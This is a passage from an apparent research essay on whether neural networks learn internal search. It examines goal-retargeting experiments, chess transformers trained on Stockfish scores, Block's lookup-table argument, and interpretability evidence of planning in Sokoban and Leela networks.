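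The main edit may have changed a belief instead of a goal. If the 11 channels record where the cheese is, the edited network still pursues the cheese but has the wrong location for it. This distinction has little practical effect when the goal is to reach a place, but it matters a great deal for Wentworth's proposal, which requires making a system pursue a different goal. The experiment also doesn't show how the network finds its way. These mazes have no loops, so the network might fill in dead ends, or follow learned rules for approaching a marked square, without comparing routes.

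### Attempts from 2025 and 2026

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) tried to retarget an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The game rewards many achievements, some of which depend on others, so it seemed likely to encourage general planning. Probes could predict the agent's next achievement from its activations, but probes given only the raw observation did just as well. Steering the agent with the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals.

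Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one only for killing cows, and then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough to make the original as good at the new task as the retrained copy. When given the weights for two tasks, the agent mostly pursued both. But each new goal needed its own round of training, and the original training had already rewarded most of the goals. The researcher concludes, correctly it seems, that the agent has goal-specific reflexes that can be made stronger or weaker, and no general reasoning that could be aimed at an arbitrary goal.

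The strongest result so far comes from language models that write code. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter model a list of two to four small tasks to program in order, such as checking a list for palindromes. They looked for attention heads (components that read information from earlier positions) that carry the next task. They then took two prompts with the same finished tasks but different next tasks. As the model continued from one prompt, they made 250 heads read the task list from the other, while the rest of the model read the original list.

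The model then wrote code for the other prompt's next task about 94% of the time, even when the two prompts asked for different programming languages. It had to write the new task in the language of the program it was already writing, so the edit can't have worked by pasting in the words of the answer. In a related experiment, the researchers replaced what the heads were looking for, so that the model treated an unfinished task as done. It skipped to the predicted task 57% of the time, compared with 3% when they edited the same number of random heads.

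This is good evidence that one set of components can serve many goals. It is weaker evidence of search, because the prompt described each task and the model had surely seen similar code in training. The model may have carried out a familiar routine without comparing ways to do the task. Redirecting the heads to another task list is also close to changing the prompt, though it shows that the prompt's influence passes through those heads.

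### Why steering a plan is weaker evidence

An experimenter can also edit a plan that a network represents, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent. The goal in Sokoban is always to put boxes on targets, so the game offers little opportunity to test other goals.

Suppose the wall on the nine-square board is at B2 and an experimenter writes the route "down, right, right, up" into a network's activations. If the piece follows that route, the network's plan controls its moves. But the experimenter worked out the route, so a network that only carries out whatever is stored in a certain place would also pass this test. If the experimenter instead changes the represented goal to C3 and the piece takes a good route there, the network had to supply the route itself.

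Changing the right part of a network can alter its behavior without showing that it has taken on a new goal. *ManipScope* (2026) replaced a robot policy's representations of the future with those from a run with a different target. The robot's commands changed, but the researchers could not establish that the new commands served the other target. They recommend measuring the direction of the change, since almost any disturbance will alter what a system does.

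Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show how to tell whether an edit changes the state a model computes from or only pushes the model toward a particular answer. They trained language models to track a state through a series of moves, then edited the model's internal record of the current state. In two versions of the task, the main model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits of the same kind in random directions. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match.

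Ordinary activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the activations, produced the desired next state 64% of the time in one version, but most of the added direction lay outside the part of the activations that held the state. Two steering edits can therefore produce similar results even when only one changes what the model computes from. The same check would work for goals. After editing the goal, the experimenter would move an obstacle and see whether the route changes to suit both the new goal and the obstacle's new position.

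### A graded test

Anyone who claims that a network can take a new goal should specify which goals, how much they differ from the training goals, and how much performance may fall. The grades below run from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| What the experimenter changes | Simplest system that could pass | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt or goal input, to a familiar goal | A table indexed by goal | GPT-OSS-20B on grids |
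| The represented goal, to a familiar goal | A switch between learned routines | Sen Sharma and colleagues, 94% |
| The represented goal, to a new example of a familiar kind | A rule such as "approach the marked square" | Mini and colleagues, partial success |
| The represented goal, to a new kind of goal | A system that can work out plans for unfamiliar goals | None of these experiments |

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) proposed an experiment that would separate two of these grades. An agent was trained alternately to fetch blue keys and purple keys, and the plan was to look for the part of it that held the goal. Copying the blue goal into the purple version would test a familiar goal. Editing the agent to fetch yellow keys, which it had never been trained to fetch, would test a new example of a familiar kind. A new kind of goal might be to avoid all keys, or to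 visit two in a given order.

The experimenter should choose the goals before looking at the results and include some that require moving away from the target at first, so that a rule of approach fails. Performance then needs a comparison at both ends, because the unedited network will reach some new goals by accident and some goals are hard for any system. One simple measure is

retained skill = (edited − unedited) / (reference − unedited)

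where each term is a success rate on the new goal, and the reference is the same kind of network after training for that goal. If the unedited network reaches a new square 20% of the time, the edited one 60% and the reference 90%, the retained skill is 40 / 70, or 57%. All three should get the same amount of computation, since extra time could hide the loss of specialised heuristics that the Stockfish example illustrates.

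Any passing score is a convention. A score of one half on unfamiliar goals would be reasonable grounds for saying that a network has machinery it can use for more than its training task. Wentworth's safety proposal would need a much higher score and evidence that the old goal no longer influences the network. A score near zero would count against general search, but the network might still plan for the one goal it has, like the network whose mark can travel only away from C2.

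## Does imitating a planner make a network a planner? Chess without explicit search

Stockfish is a planner by almost any definition, because it works through possible continuations of a chess game and scores the positions they reach. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict Stockfish's scores, then had the networks play without tree search. The networks play strong chess, but whether they plan depends on whether reproducing a planner's choices is enough.

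### Learning from Stockfish's scores

Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess, containing about 530 million different positions. For every legal move in each position, they had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days.

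They compared three things a network could learn from this data:

- The value of a move. The network receives a position and a legal move, and predicts the chance of winning. To choose a move, the player runs the network once for each legal move and takes the highest score.
- The value of a position. The player applies the rules to find the position after each legal move, runs the network on all of them, and picks the one that is worst for the opponent.
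- The best move. The network receives a position and names a move in a single pass. Researchers call this behavioural cloning.

The three main models, with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters, learned the values of moves. Ruoss and colleagues compared them with Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. The last two combine neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same design. The puzzle test had 10,000 positions, and a player had to find every move of each solution.

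| Player | Tree search during play | Tournament rating | Lichess rating against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9M network | no | 2025 | 2054 | 88.9% |
| 136M network | no | 2259 | 2156 | 94.5% |
| 270M network | no | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 | not reported | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | yes | 2711 | 2713 | 99.8% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 2620 | 99.6% |

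The ratings use the Elo scale, on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated d points below the opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. The 270M network is rated 412 points below its teacher, so in 100 games it should score about 8.5 against the teacher and about 4 against Leela with tree search.

The same network is rated 2895 from 174 games of blitz, or fast chess, against people on Lichess, almost 600 points above its rating against bots. This doesn't show that it is stronger than Stockfish, whose 2713 came from games against bots. Ruoss and colleagues call the network's 2895 grandmaster level and suggest three reasons for the gap between its two ratings: people often resign lost positions while bots play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and bots may punish the network's occasional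 tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind because nobody has tested one at the slow time controls of classical chess.

### The part of the search outside the network

"Without search" here means the player never examines the opponent's replies. It still scores every legal move and plays the one with the best score. Ordinary code lists and compares the moves, and the network only provides the scores. In the version that learned the values of positions, ordinary code also computes the position each move leads to. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, use the same method with their own network and describe it as emulating a search of depth one.

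In games against people and bots, the player also used Stockfish to help finish games it was already winning. The Stockfish scores used in training put every forced win at 100%, so the network couldn't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, and it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. When the network's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's scores agreed, the player chose the one Stockfish ranked highest. The switching isn't evidence against planning, since a search that valued all wins equally could do the same.

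A network that outputs its move directly is a cleaner test because no outside code compares the options. In a smaller experiment with 9M-parameter networks trained on one million games, the network that output moves directly solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 77.5% for the one that scored positions and 83.3% for the one that scored moves. In a tournament among the three, it finished 492 points below the network that scored moves. Part of this gap came from the amount of data, because each position provides only one best move but about 30 move scores. When all three networks trained on 40 million examples, the gap fell to 252 points. The direct network's examples still contained less information, because they left out how good the other moves were.

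Leela's networks allow a fairer comparison because the same network can play both ways. The policy output gives a probability for each move, and the other output estimates the result of the game. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that the policy learns to predict how often a tree search visited each move, so it too imitates a planner. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested the Leela project's newer transformer, Leela-CF, and an older convolutional network, Leela-CNN. The table gives their ratings for both ways of playing.

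| Network | Source of ratings | Names a move | Scores every legal move | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Ruoss and colleagues | 1777 | 1992 | 215 |
| Leela T82 | Ruoss and colleagues | 2292 | 2418 | 126 |
| CF-240M | Monroe and Chalmers | 2347 | 2385 | 38 |
| Leela-CNN | Monroe and colleagues | 2096 | 2168 | 72 |
| Leela-CF | Monroe and colleagues | 2374 | 2466 | 92 |

Scoring every legal move therefore adds between 38 and 215 points. A full tree search adds much more. With 400 simulations per move, Leela T82 reached 2858, 440 points above the better of its two results without a tree.

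Still, most of the newer networks' strength comes from a single pass. When Leela-CF outputs its move directly, it uses less than 2% of the computation of the 270M network, which has to score every legal move, and rates 75 points higher. The strongest programs continue to search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, but these come from a different rating list and aren't comparable with the figures above.

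### Why memorisation is not the explanation

Ruoss and colleagues drew their ordinary test positions from a later month of Lichess games and found that 14.7% of them also appeared in the training data, mostly from early in the game. Only 1.33% of the puzzles did, or about 133 of the 10,000. Even if the 270M network solved all 133 from memory, it must have solved 95.3% of the others. The network is also too small to hold its training data as a list, because it would have to fit about 57 move scores into each parameter.

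This is a good argument against a lookup table, but it counts only exact matches. Suppose a puzzle differs from a training position by one pawn on the far side of the board. A network that has learned to ignore that pawn can give the right answer without having seen the puzzle or worked out any continuation. Much of what strong players know about chess is of this kind, such as which arrangements of pieces usually allow an attack on the king.

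Ruoss and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm can be distilled into a transformer. Their results show that the network approximates Stockfish's scores, but it might do so by a different method. For example, suppose a program sums the whole numbers from 1 to n by adding them one at a time, and a learner that sees many of its answers discovers the formula n(n + 1)/2. The learner would give 5,050 for n = 100 without adding up the list, even if that case had been missing from its examples.

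### Amortized or direct optimization

The title of Ruoss and colleagues' paper describes the network as doing amortized planning. Direct optimization, by contrast, compares possible answers each time it solves a problem. Stockfish takes about 1.5 seconds to score all the legal moves in a position this way, and the 270M network takes about 0.06 seconds. If we ignore the computation used in training and the network's weaker play, the time saved would equal the 8,864 days of Stockfish's work after about 520 million moves.

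The best player combines amortized scoring with a direct comparison of the moves. Only the move-naming player looks fully amortized from outside, and even that network might compare a few continuations during its forward pass. Monroe and colleagues cite evidence of learned look-ahead inside an earlier Leela network.

Ruoss and colleagues considered this possibility when they varied the number of layers, since a deeper network has room for more steps of search. With the parameter count fixed, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with sixteen and 79.5% with thirty-two. So depth helps up to a point, but it would also help with any other calculation that takes several steps.

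A direct optimizer should cope with strange positions as long as its rules and scoring still apply, and it should improve with more time. An amortized optimizer should get worse as positions become less like its training data.

### Unfamiliar boards

In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are of little use. Ruoss and colleagues' 9M network was rated 2054 in standard chess and 1539 in Chess960, both against bots. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) states that the 270M network fell toward amateur level in Chess960, but Ruoss and colleagues report a Chess960 rating only for the 9M network.

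In a more detailed test, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a new 270M-parameter network to name Stockfish's best move. They removed from the training data every position in which a player had more pieces of some type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions can arise legally when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. The network could name illegal moves as well as legal ones.

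| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces than usual | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Several rooks and up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had learned how pieces move well enough to apply the rules to boards unlike any in its training, but choosing good moves was harder. The low agreement on starting positions is partly misleading because many first moves are about equally good. On puzzles with unusual sets of pieces, where usually only one move works, the network found the whole solution to 54.7%, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. Its success on these puzzles therefore didn't depend on having seen those combinations of pieces.

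In full games, how well the model adapted to Chess960 depended on the opponent. Its Lichess rating was about the same in standard chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it finished third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people also lose their opening knowledge in Chess960, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games.

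The network also played Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. It finished behind all five versions of Fairy-Stockfish, a program that supports such variants, though it won 107 of its 500 games. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because it has no way to represent Black's goal.

These results fit the amortized description fairly well, but they do not rule out search inside the network. A search that relied on learned scores would also play worse where those scores were unreliable. The network tested was much weaker than the one that reached 2895, so a stronger network might adapt better.

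### Mates at different distances

Leela's newer network becomes less accurate as forced mates get longer. Miłosz and colleagues tested its single-pass play, mostly on positions collected for *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five.

The network solves fewer of the longer mates partly because they require more correct moves, but it also seems to find the first move less often. After a correct first move and the opponent's reply, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the resulting positions are about as hard as those in the mate-in-four test, the network finds the first move of a mate in five about 58.0 / 77.2 = 75% of the time. The same calculation gives 83% for a mate in four, 94% for a mate in three and 99% for a mate in two.

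An exhaustive search to a fixed depth would find every mate within that depth, and its success rate would drop sharply beyond it. The gradual fall in the network's success rate counts against such a search. However, a selective search that follows only promising moves could also miss more mates as they get longer, and so could a set of rules about dangerous positions.

Miłosz and colleagues then trained the network further by having it play against itself without tree search. They wanted to move beyond imitation because a move that suits a program with search may not be best for a network without it, and because the two reach different positions. After 2,000 training steps, accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%. The best version gained about 17 ± 8 rating points, though part of that gain may be luck because they tried many settings.

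The extra training mostly promoted moves the network had nearly chosen. In 71% of the positions it had originally got wrong, the correct move was its second choice. The two versions that Miłosz and colleagues examined didn't find the correct move in any of the 390 positions where the original network had given it a probability below 5%. Some of the original errors may have arisen late in the forward pass, since earlier work on a smaller Leela network found cases where the final layer overrode a winning move.

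Another experiment gives a reason not to use puzzles as a measure of planning. Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points, and it scored 22% in games against the original. A network can therefore get closer to a planner's answers in positions decided by tactics while playing whole games much worse.

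### Block's machine

Ruoss and colleagues' network still falls short of Stockfish, so it is not quite the near-perfect copy of a planner that Guez and colleagues asked about. It also doesn't clearly pass their three behavioural tests. It generalises to new positions, but it learned from billions of examples, and extra thinking time can't help it because its pass has a fixed length. A better network of this kind could match Stockfish and still fail the thinking-time test. Someone who defines planning by behaviour therefore has to decide whether good moves are enough or whether the player must also respond to extra time as a planner would.

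In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no amount of matching behaviour could settle a similar question, whether a machine is intelligent. He was criticising the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block defends psychologism, his name for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. This view implies that two systems could respond identically to every possible input and yet only one of them be intelligent.

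*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) describes a machine that Block used to argue that passing the Turing test doesn't prove intelligence. Programmers store every possible one-hour conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. When the judge types a line, the machine finds the stored conversations that match the exchange so far, picks one, and types its next line. The machine would pass the test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence came from the programmers.

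A lookup table could in principle store Stockfish's reply to every sequence of moves an opponent might make. It would play exactly as Stockfish does without working out any moves during the game. If the opponent has about 30 legal moves each turn, a table for games of 40 moves needs roughly 30⁴⁰, or 10⁵⁹, entries, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A table indexed by position would be smaller, since different games can reach the same position, but it would still be too large to build.

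The usual reply to Block starts from this difficulty. Stuart Shieber, in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), argues that no machine that had merely memorised its answers could pass the Turing Test. McDermott reports two related replies. One is to require the program to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its knowledge. The other is that, although the table would not think, this is an objection only if Turing meant to define thinking, and not if he wanted a test that works in the actual world, where such a machine is impossible.

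The reply that a complete table of chess moves would be impossibly large helps us interpret evidence about real networks, but it doesn't settle what planning is. If planning meant only making a planner's moves, such a table would plan, which seems wrong if planning means working out consequences at the moment of decision. As with the grid puzzles, size rules out complete memorisation, but a real network could still be searching or applying a large collection of good rules.

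McDermott has another objection to Block. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled a human mind. An automatic process could convert it into a table by working out every response in advance, without anyone inventing the replies. The table would be an optimized version of the program, and McDermott argues that we should attribute to it whatever mental states we attribute to the program. By the same reasoning, we might attribute Stockfish's planning to a network distilled from it. This argument explains where the network's good moves come from more persuasively than it explains what happens during a game.

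Block's problem is also less severe for chess networks than for machines that converse. If a judge tells Block's machine that the rules of some game have changed, it can reply sensibly because its table covers everything a judge could type. A chess network's input holds only a position, so nobody can tell it about a new rule. An experimenter can still change the rules, and a chess table would then fail like the table player in reversed tic-tac-toe. A network that searches might fail too, because its search could have the old rules built in.

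*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows it to be unintelligent. This argument could rescue a behavioural definition of planning if the table's behaviour always differed somewhere from a planner's. In ordinary chess it would not differ, because the table is built to make the same moves as Stockfish.

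Block's view allows intelligent systems to work in different ways. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but whose minds work very differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Similarly, a chess network could count as a planner without copying Stockfish's search tree, but producing the same moves wouldn't be enough.

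## What one would have to find inside a network to call it search

If matching a planner's moves doesn't make a network a planner, evidence of search has to come from the network's activations and weights. Six findings would together make a strong case for search as Hubinger and colleagues defined it in 2019: that the network represents several candidates at once, predicts a consequence for each, scores each, compares them and drops some, repeats the process, and acts on the result.

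Existing lists can be too specific. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists eight signs of planning in reinforcement learning agents, which closely follow what Bush and colleagues found in a Sokoban agent. Some of these signs, such as revising a plan when the current route is infeasible, would apply to any network. Another requires that a probe can read the plan from the cell states of ConvLSTM layers, which a transformer doesn't have. A general list should describe what the parts of a search do and leave open how a network stores them.

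### Six signatures and what can imitate them

Suppose walls fill B2 and B3 on the nine-square board, the piece is at A2, and the goal is C2. Moving up leads to a dead end at A3, but the piece can get around the walls to the goal in four moves by going down, right, right, and up.

A network that searches between two first moves, "up" and "down", should at some point hold both as candidates. To show this, an experimenter needs probes that can read both moves from the same activations, including on boards where the network later rejects one of them. A probe for the route the network eventually takes is not enough. Even finding both moves can reflect uncertainty rather than search. A policy built from rules of thumb might give "up" a probability of 40% and "down" 60%, and probes would find both.

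The activations should also contain a predicted consequence for each candidate. The predicted dead end at A3 is stronger evidence because the piece never goes there. But a probe can also easily read the future of an agent that acts from habit. A better test is to remove the wall at B3 and check that the prediction for "up" changes while the prediction for "down" stays the same.

A score is a number that rises when a candidate's predicted outcome improves. A higher score makes the network more likely to choose that candidate. Stored values also rank actions, so they can look like scores. But in a search the score depends on the prediction, so editing the prediction should change the score.

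To test whether a network compares two candidate moves, an experimenter can weaken the leading candidate and see whether the rejected one recovers, or cut the connections between them and see whether both survive. The effect has to appear before the network's last step, which turns raw numbers into probabilities that sum to one. After that step, lowering one move's probability raises the others even if the network never compared them.

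Repetition means the network applies the same operation to its own earlier results, such as extending a partial route one square at a time. The experimenter can read the candidates after each tick or layer and check whether the same weights update them each time. Repetition alone is weak evidence of search, because dead-end filling also repeats an operation but never compares routes. It isn't strictly necessary either, because a network could score every candidate once and pick the best.

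Finally, the candidates should affect the action. If the experimenter strengthens the network's representation of "up", the piece should go up. An edit might also change the output directly or just disrupt the network, so the experimenter should compare it with random edits of the same size. A failed edit doesn't rule out look-ahead, because later layers can override a move that earlier layers found.

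Each sign of search can also appear without search, so the links between the signs matter most. The best evidence would show that changing a prediction changes a candidate's score, that changing the score changes which candidate is selected, and that the selected candidate determines the move.

### Reading a Sokoban agent's plans

Bush and colleagues looked for evidence that a DRC(3,3) agent meets all three of their conditions by forming plans, evaluating them, and acting under their influence. They guessed that it would store its plan square by square, since what happens to a square in Sokoban depends on its neighbours. For each square, their probes predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never. The smallest probes read only the 32 activations at the square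 in question.

For most squares the answer is "never", so a probe could be right nearly all the time without predicting a single push. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines how often a probe's answer is right with how many of the true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. Averaging their figures over the five answers gives these scores for box pushes:

| What the probe can see | Raw board | Agent's middle layer |
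|---|---|---|
| One square | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| A patch of three by three squares | 0.52 | 0.95 |

For the agent's own movements, the one-square probe scored 0.86 on the middle layer and 0.23 on the raw board.

The gap shows that the probes didn't work out the pushes themselves. It also shows that the agent looks ahead, since an agent that decided each push only on reaching the box would have no reason to store pushes many moves in advance. It doesn't show how the agent found those pushes. The raw-board probe's input covers at most nine squares, while the activations at one square depend on the whole board, so a probe on any network that had already chosen its future pushes would beat this baseline, however the network chose them.

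The interventions test whether the stored plan guides the agent. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent takes the short route by default. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the squares of the short route, and added the direction that leads into the long route at its start. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

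| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These edits specify only the beginning of the long route, so the agent had to supply the rest. The random edits are a noisy control, though, because their success rates for the agent's route had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across edits. The result for boxes in the last layer is the clearest.

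There is much less evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. Bush and colleagues call this evidence qualitative, and it consists mostly of examples from levels they designed to make plans easy to see. In one, the agent first plans to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would seal the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and its target. Over the next few ticks, the plan changes to a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another, the agent first plans to push two boxes to the same target, then changes the plan for the box that can go to a different one. When Bush and colleagues added walls across planned routes partway through a level, the plans also changed to other routes.

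An agent that evaluates plans would do all this. But the same behaviour could also arise if information about the corridor took a few ticks to spread across the board and a learned rule then redirected the box. Bush and colleagues don't report how often bad routes appear and disappear in ordinary levels. Their interventions show that plans guide behaviour, but not how the agent arrived at them.

The one quantitative result on refinement has a similar problem. Over 15 extra ticks at the start of a level, the plan became a better prediction of what the agent later did. Bush and colleagues interpret this as the plan improving, but the prediction would also get better if the agent committed more firmly to a bad plan. To test evaluation directly, one would have to find the signal that marks a route as bad and remove it.

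### How routes grow and die inside the network

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced plans to particular channels and to the weights that connect them. Their DRC(3,3) has 96 channels, each a grid of activations the size of the board, and they identified 59 as parts of the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover up to about 50 steps ahead.

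The network builds a plan as follows:

1. Routes start at both ends. The first weights that read the board switch on squares leading away from each box and squares leading up to each target.
2. Routes grow one square at a time. One set of weights copies a value to the next square in the same direction, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker weights pass the value to a channel for a different direction, which makes the route turn. Because the turning weights are weaker, a route tends to run straight until something stops it.
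3. Routes stop at walls and targets, where other inputs add negative values that cancel the spreading activation.
4. Dead ends lose strength. The weights that extend a route also carry negative values back along it, so a route that hits a wall weakens from the wall toward the last turning point.
5. Rival directions compete. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another until the strongest remains. The long-term channels are exempt, so the network can store a later push from a square that another box will cross first.
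6. The surviving plan sets the move. Box routes feed into channels for the agent's own route, and a few further channels pick out the direction at the agent's current square.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran two experiments to test the parts of this account that Bush and colleagues could only illustrate. In a 20-by-20 level, a route growing back from the target reached a fork, took the wrong branch and hit a wall. Negative values then spread back to the fork, the wrong branch faded, and the right one connected to the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the wrong branch remained and the plan ran through the wall. They repeated this in 512 levels, at places where part of a plan had faded next to a negative value. Forcing that value to be positive stopped the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest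 the short-term figure is lower because negative values there also serve other purposes, including the competition between directions.

To study that competition, they built a level with two equally good routes from a box to its target. Both routes appeared in the activations after the first tick, and the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The comparison therefore happens inside the network, well before it outputs a move.

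These results also explain why extra thinking time didn't help the network with large zig-zag levels. The values fade as a route grows longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25.

The score is the hardest part to interpret. The same number records that a push belongs to a route and how strong that route is. To find out what the number measures, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partial routes already in its memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because that route's values were stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, the network chose the shorter one. It therefore selects the first strong connection, which is usually the shorter route. The score doesn't measure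 length, even though training deducted 0.1 points for every step.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function. This is right if an explicit objective can be whatever standard the mechanism uses to select, as Hubinger interpreted the term on the AXRP podcast. A stricter reading would require a standard separable from the routes, which the network lacks because the same weights extend a route and set its value. The conference version of the paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, drops "value function" from its title and says that the weights represent part of a learned transition model. "Part of" is accurate because the network works out routes for each box separately and doesn't predict whole boards. Taufeeque and colleagues also can't explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, and 21 of the 96 channels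 have no known meaning.

### One line of play, then two

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela, a chess engine that wasn't trained for research. The network is a transformer with one position for each of the 64 squares. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves in a single pass but a weaker network doesn't. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed board into the run on the original board, one square at a time.

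The third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Copying activations in layer 10 on the square where that move lands cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55.

They also traced how some of this information travels. One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Blocking only that link, one of about 1.5 million attention values, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the movement patterns of knights, bishops or rooks. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece that moves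 there. The effect was at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, which suggests that the network uses information about what the piece could do from that square. A probe identified the third move's square 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

This is good evidence of look-ahead, but only along the correct line. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela compares lines, which is "what one might call *search*". They also chose positions where look-ahead was likely, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games.

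Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested two lines at once, using 609 puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Corrupting the square where one line's third move lands often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move. The later part of a line that Leela might not play therefore affects its choice, which Jenner and colleagues had not shown.

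This still isn't evidence that the network compares the lines internally. If each line supports its own first move, damaging one line lowers that move's raw score, and the final conversion to probabilities automatically raises the other move's probability. Cruz also found that the head in layer 12 seems to carry information back separately for each line. These results would fit a network that assesses each line independently and then ranks the moves. Sourbut would count that as deliberation, since the network rates more than one proposal, but it lacks the suppression that Taufeeque and colleagues found in Sokoban.

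Cruz extended the look-ahead results to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe's accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh move it was poor but still better than on a random network. The same head helps with third, fifth and seventh moves when the squares form a similar pattern, so the mechanism isn't tied to one distance. But the head matters much less for other patterns, and more when the line ends in checkmate. Partly because of this mix of general and specialised behaviour, Cruz declines to say whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

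There is also a gap in the evidence about the opponent's replies, which a chess search has to consider. Cruz found no puzzle type in which patching a separate square for either reply (the second or fourth move) had a large direct effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be obvious. Probes can decode these replies to some extent, so the network may use them in a way that patching single squares misses.

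### A search problem solved without scoring anything

The list is hard to apply to a network that solves a search problem by other means. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on graphs, here sets of points joined by one-way links. Given the links in random order, a start and a goal, the model must name the next point on a path to the goal.

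One of their examples has the links 8→3, 8→4, 3→6, 4→1 and 2→3, with the start at 8 and the goal at 6. In an idealised version of the learned method, the model first records that 8 leads to 3 and 4, that 3 leads to 6, and that 4 leads to 1. The next layer merges these sets. Since 8 leads to 3 and 3 leads to 6, the set for 8 now includes 6. The answer is 3, the neighbour of 8 from which the model can reach the goal.

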